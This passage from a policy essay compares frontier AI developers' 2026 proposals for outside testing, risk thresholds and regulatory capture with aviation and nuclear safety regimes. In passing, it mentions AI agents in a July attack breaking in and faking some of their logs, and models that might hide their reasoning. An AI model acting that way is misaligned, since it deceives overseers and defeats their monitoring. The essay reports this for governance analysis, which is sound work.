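The heads of the three leading American developers accept this, at least in part. In the summer of 2026 each backed a plan for outside testing:

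- Amodei wants a qualified third party to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A federal agency could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, with outside assessors checking companies periodically.
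- Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Companies would volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass.

In the Financial Times, Altman also proposed an international forum. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and would use access to models and markets to make countries cooperate.

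Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the most explicit about how the companies' role should change. They would at first advise the standards body on its tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to fit them. Companies would keep working with the body on serious faults found after release. This is a sensible use of repair experience, although the industry would supply most of the money. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

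OpenAI's plan gives companies a more lasting influence. CAISI would write the methods for measuring dangers such as recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up its own development, but it would do so with developers and use measurements they supplied. Khan writes, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." She considers the developers' role in measurement the most durable source of power in the plan, because whoever designs the measurement largely determines what counts as dangerous.

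She wants to keep the companies involved because they employ most of the people who know how to do this work. She proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body. She adds that the government could test the models itself instead of building a new industry of private assessors, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. It would need to hire people from the companies it tests, so it would also need rules on conflicts of interest and on staff moving between government and those companies.

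Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for a larger industry role in Europe. In September, Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that the two companies favoured combining government oversight with industry practices that evolve quickly. They said this could address cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom".

Hassabis expects to revise his tests about every three months. No parliament could keep up with that, which is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of legislation. But a public body could revise them as often if it had the staff. Khan points out that a body free to change its standards is also continuously open to influence from the best-informed company, which is why American agencies normally have to publish proposed rules, invite comments and give reasons.

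All three plans focus on release, which is too late for failures during testing, such as the July attack. But under OpenAI's blueprint, outside assessors would also examine powerful models in internal use and the company's monitoring. Amodei's later proposal for evaluators inside AI companies would also help with failures during testing.

### How much risk to accept

Builders can estimate how often a fault will occur and how quickly they could stop it, but those figures don't show that the risk is worth taking. OpenAI's simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 100 million replies would contain about 16,000 such answers. An engineer may know how to halve that number. But repairing models does not make anyone a better judge of whether 8,000 would be tolerable, which depends on how much weight people give to the model's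 benefits and to the safety of those it might help someone hurt.

At present, companies mostly decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) described its process as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk.

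The builders disagree most over who should have the final say. Amodei would let the government block or reverse a release if outside tests showed an unacceptable danger in one of his four areas. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three leaders favour bodies that can limit access to models that are too dangerous, but OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give CAISI that power.

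The blueprint would also let a company release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. For example, if the deadline were 30 days and CAISI had one team that took 20 days per evaluation, it would miss the deadline for two of three models submitted on the same day. Khan notes that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead. She also points out that liability after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

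A serious argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that a government able to block any model might use that power to punish a company or censor its product. Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had already delayed wide releases under pressure from the Trump administration, and that Hassabis thought such ad hoc dealings were unsustainable. Amodei proposes restricting the power to four dangers and adding protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That would still leave room for abuse, but it addresses the objection without giving the decision to the company that profits from a release.

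OpenAI's blueprint states that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. That principle is hard to reconcile with letting a developer overrule the government's evaluator on every release.

### Whether to build a system at all

Repair experience contributes least to decisions about systems that do not exist yet, because nobody has repaired them. Developers can still give important evidence. They are likely to be the first to learn that a new model hides its reasoning or that a safeguard has stopped working, and a regulator would want to know that before the next training run.

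SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code do not require companies to get government permission before training a frontier model. The builders' proposals mention stopping or slowing down but leave the trigger vague. Hassabis writes that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide this. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may be needed if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but thinks it is too early to design such measures. In its September appeal for national rules, OpenAI wrote that safety should take priority if the industry cannot meet certain standards without slowing capability growth.

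Someone has to use these statements to make a decision about a particular system, and a company may already have spent billions of dollars on it. That company should have to disclose what it knows, but its record of fixing failures is no reason to let it make the decision.

### Profit, disclosure and capture

Critics can accept that builders are honest about safety and still worry about their financial incentives. Frontier companies buy enormous amounts of computing power with money from investors and larger technology firms that expect a return. A rule that delays a launch costs these companies money, and staff who sincerely believe in regulation can still find the arguments for a cheaper rule more convincing.

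Builders can reply that Amodei is asking for a government power to block Anthropic's own models, which would be a strange request from a company that wanted light regulation. Also, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, so even one that cares only about safety might lobby for rules that bind everyone.

These are good replies to the charge that builders always want weak rules, but they do not answer the charge of regulatory capture, which is that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Established companies can benefit from strict rules too. The Next Web points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington contacts to get through a demanding certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but Khan observes that under OpenAI's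 similar approach a start-up would still face the full cost when it tried to join the leaders. Whether that cost is fair depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and the leading companies have an interest in both.

Companies' record on disclosure also supports the critics, since OpenAI said nothing about the wiki posts and X left Grok out of its risk reports. OpenAI's new reporting deadlines are an improvement, but a company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient, and a law would prevent this. Withdrawing a popular product is even harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

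### What David Robinson saw at OpenAI

David Robinson doubts a central assumption of the argument from repair, that fixing problems as they appear is a safe way to work. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the framework it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

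Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of an approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. According to extracts that thezvi published, he knew of no colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. If he is right, AI companies lack some of the experience needed to write safety rules, and people in other industries have it.

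OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which gives the reply some support. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson's central point that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI.

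The essay also restarted an argument about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that if people now know it is too dangerous to scale AI much further, they learned this from iterative deployment. Brundage then narrowed his complaint to companies that release models with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. A regulator could apply that distinction by asking a company, before a release, which flaws it knows of and what it expects to learn from public use that it could not learn from testing.

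thezvi thinks Robinson's remedy would be a great improvement but still not enough for superintelligence, and Robinson himself says that making models choose safely when nobody is watching requires new science. One former employee's account cannot establish what a whole company is like. It does show, however, that a legislator can learn from builders' experience without relying on the builders' management. Employees can give evidence too, and SB 53 protects those who report certain dangers from retaliation.

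### How aviation separates the roles

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. It invites the manufacturer, the engine maker and the airline to send technical staff, who help examine the wreckage and interpret the flight data under the board's direction. The companies may propose findings, but they cannot send lawyers or release information on their own. The board's members vote on the probable cause and recommend changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to require them.

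This arrangement uses the manufacturer's knowledge without letting it judge itself. The board can also impose sanctions, as it did in 2024 when it cut off Boeing's access to information about an investigation after the company had discussed it with reporters. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI set the limits for the investigators.

Certification of new aircraft relies much more on the manufacturer. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Its MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. House of Representatives investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator in 2012, and that he considered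 the results catastrophic. They also found that Boeing had not told the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, and Boeing began work on a software repair. The FAA estimated that without a repair about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

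Boeing knew the aircraft better than anyone and had started to fix it. Confidence in that fix was part of the case for keeping the aircraft in service, which led to the second crash. In December 2020 Congress kept the system of delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the manufacturer's employees who act for the agency, and check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical features. For AI, this supports letting developers do some of the testing while the regulator checks the most dangerous assumptions itself.

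Aviation is a less helpful model in other respects. An airliner crash is obvious, but OpenAI took more than two months to discover some of its agents' break-ins. Agents in the July attack also faked some of their logs, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder. Aircraft designs change slowly after regulators certify them, and methods for measuring their safety have been agreed for decades. Developers may change an AI model or its instructions every week, and no accepted way to measure loss of control exists yet.

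### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant roughly every two years, observe the work and grade the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, which makes operators more willing to discuss mistakes. However, chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the results. Operators have a strong reason to take part because one bad accident could turn the public against every plant.

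Peer review in the nuclear industry is the best precedent for giving builders a large role. Reactor operators review one another and share the lessons from a fault at one plant with the rest. AI companies could do something similar with failures such as OpenAI's message board. Most leading companies already belong to an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum.

However, INPO has always worked beside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants and can close them. INPO had criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, and it took an order from the commission to make the company act. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's directors, and the chief executive soon left.

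Peer review and a regulator together do not guarantee safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Peer review had not prevented the damage, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the plant run several weeks past the date by which it originally wanted an inspection.

AI companies would also find peer review harder than the utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a company lost little by explaining its mistakes to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a training fault could show competitors how a company trains its models. In July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, Congress had not yet passed meaningful federal legislation on AI. An AI version of INPO set up then would have had no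 regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut down a company's operation when its peers' advice failed.
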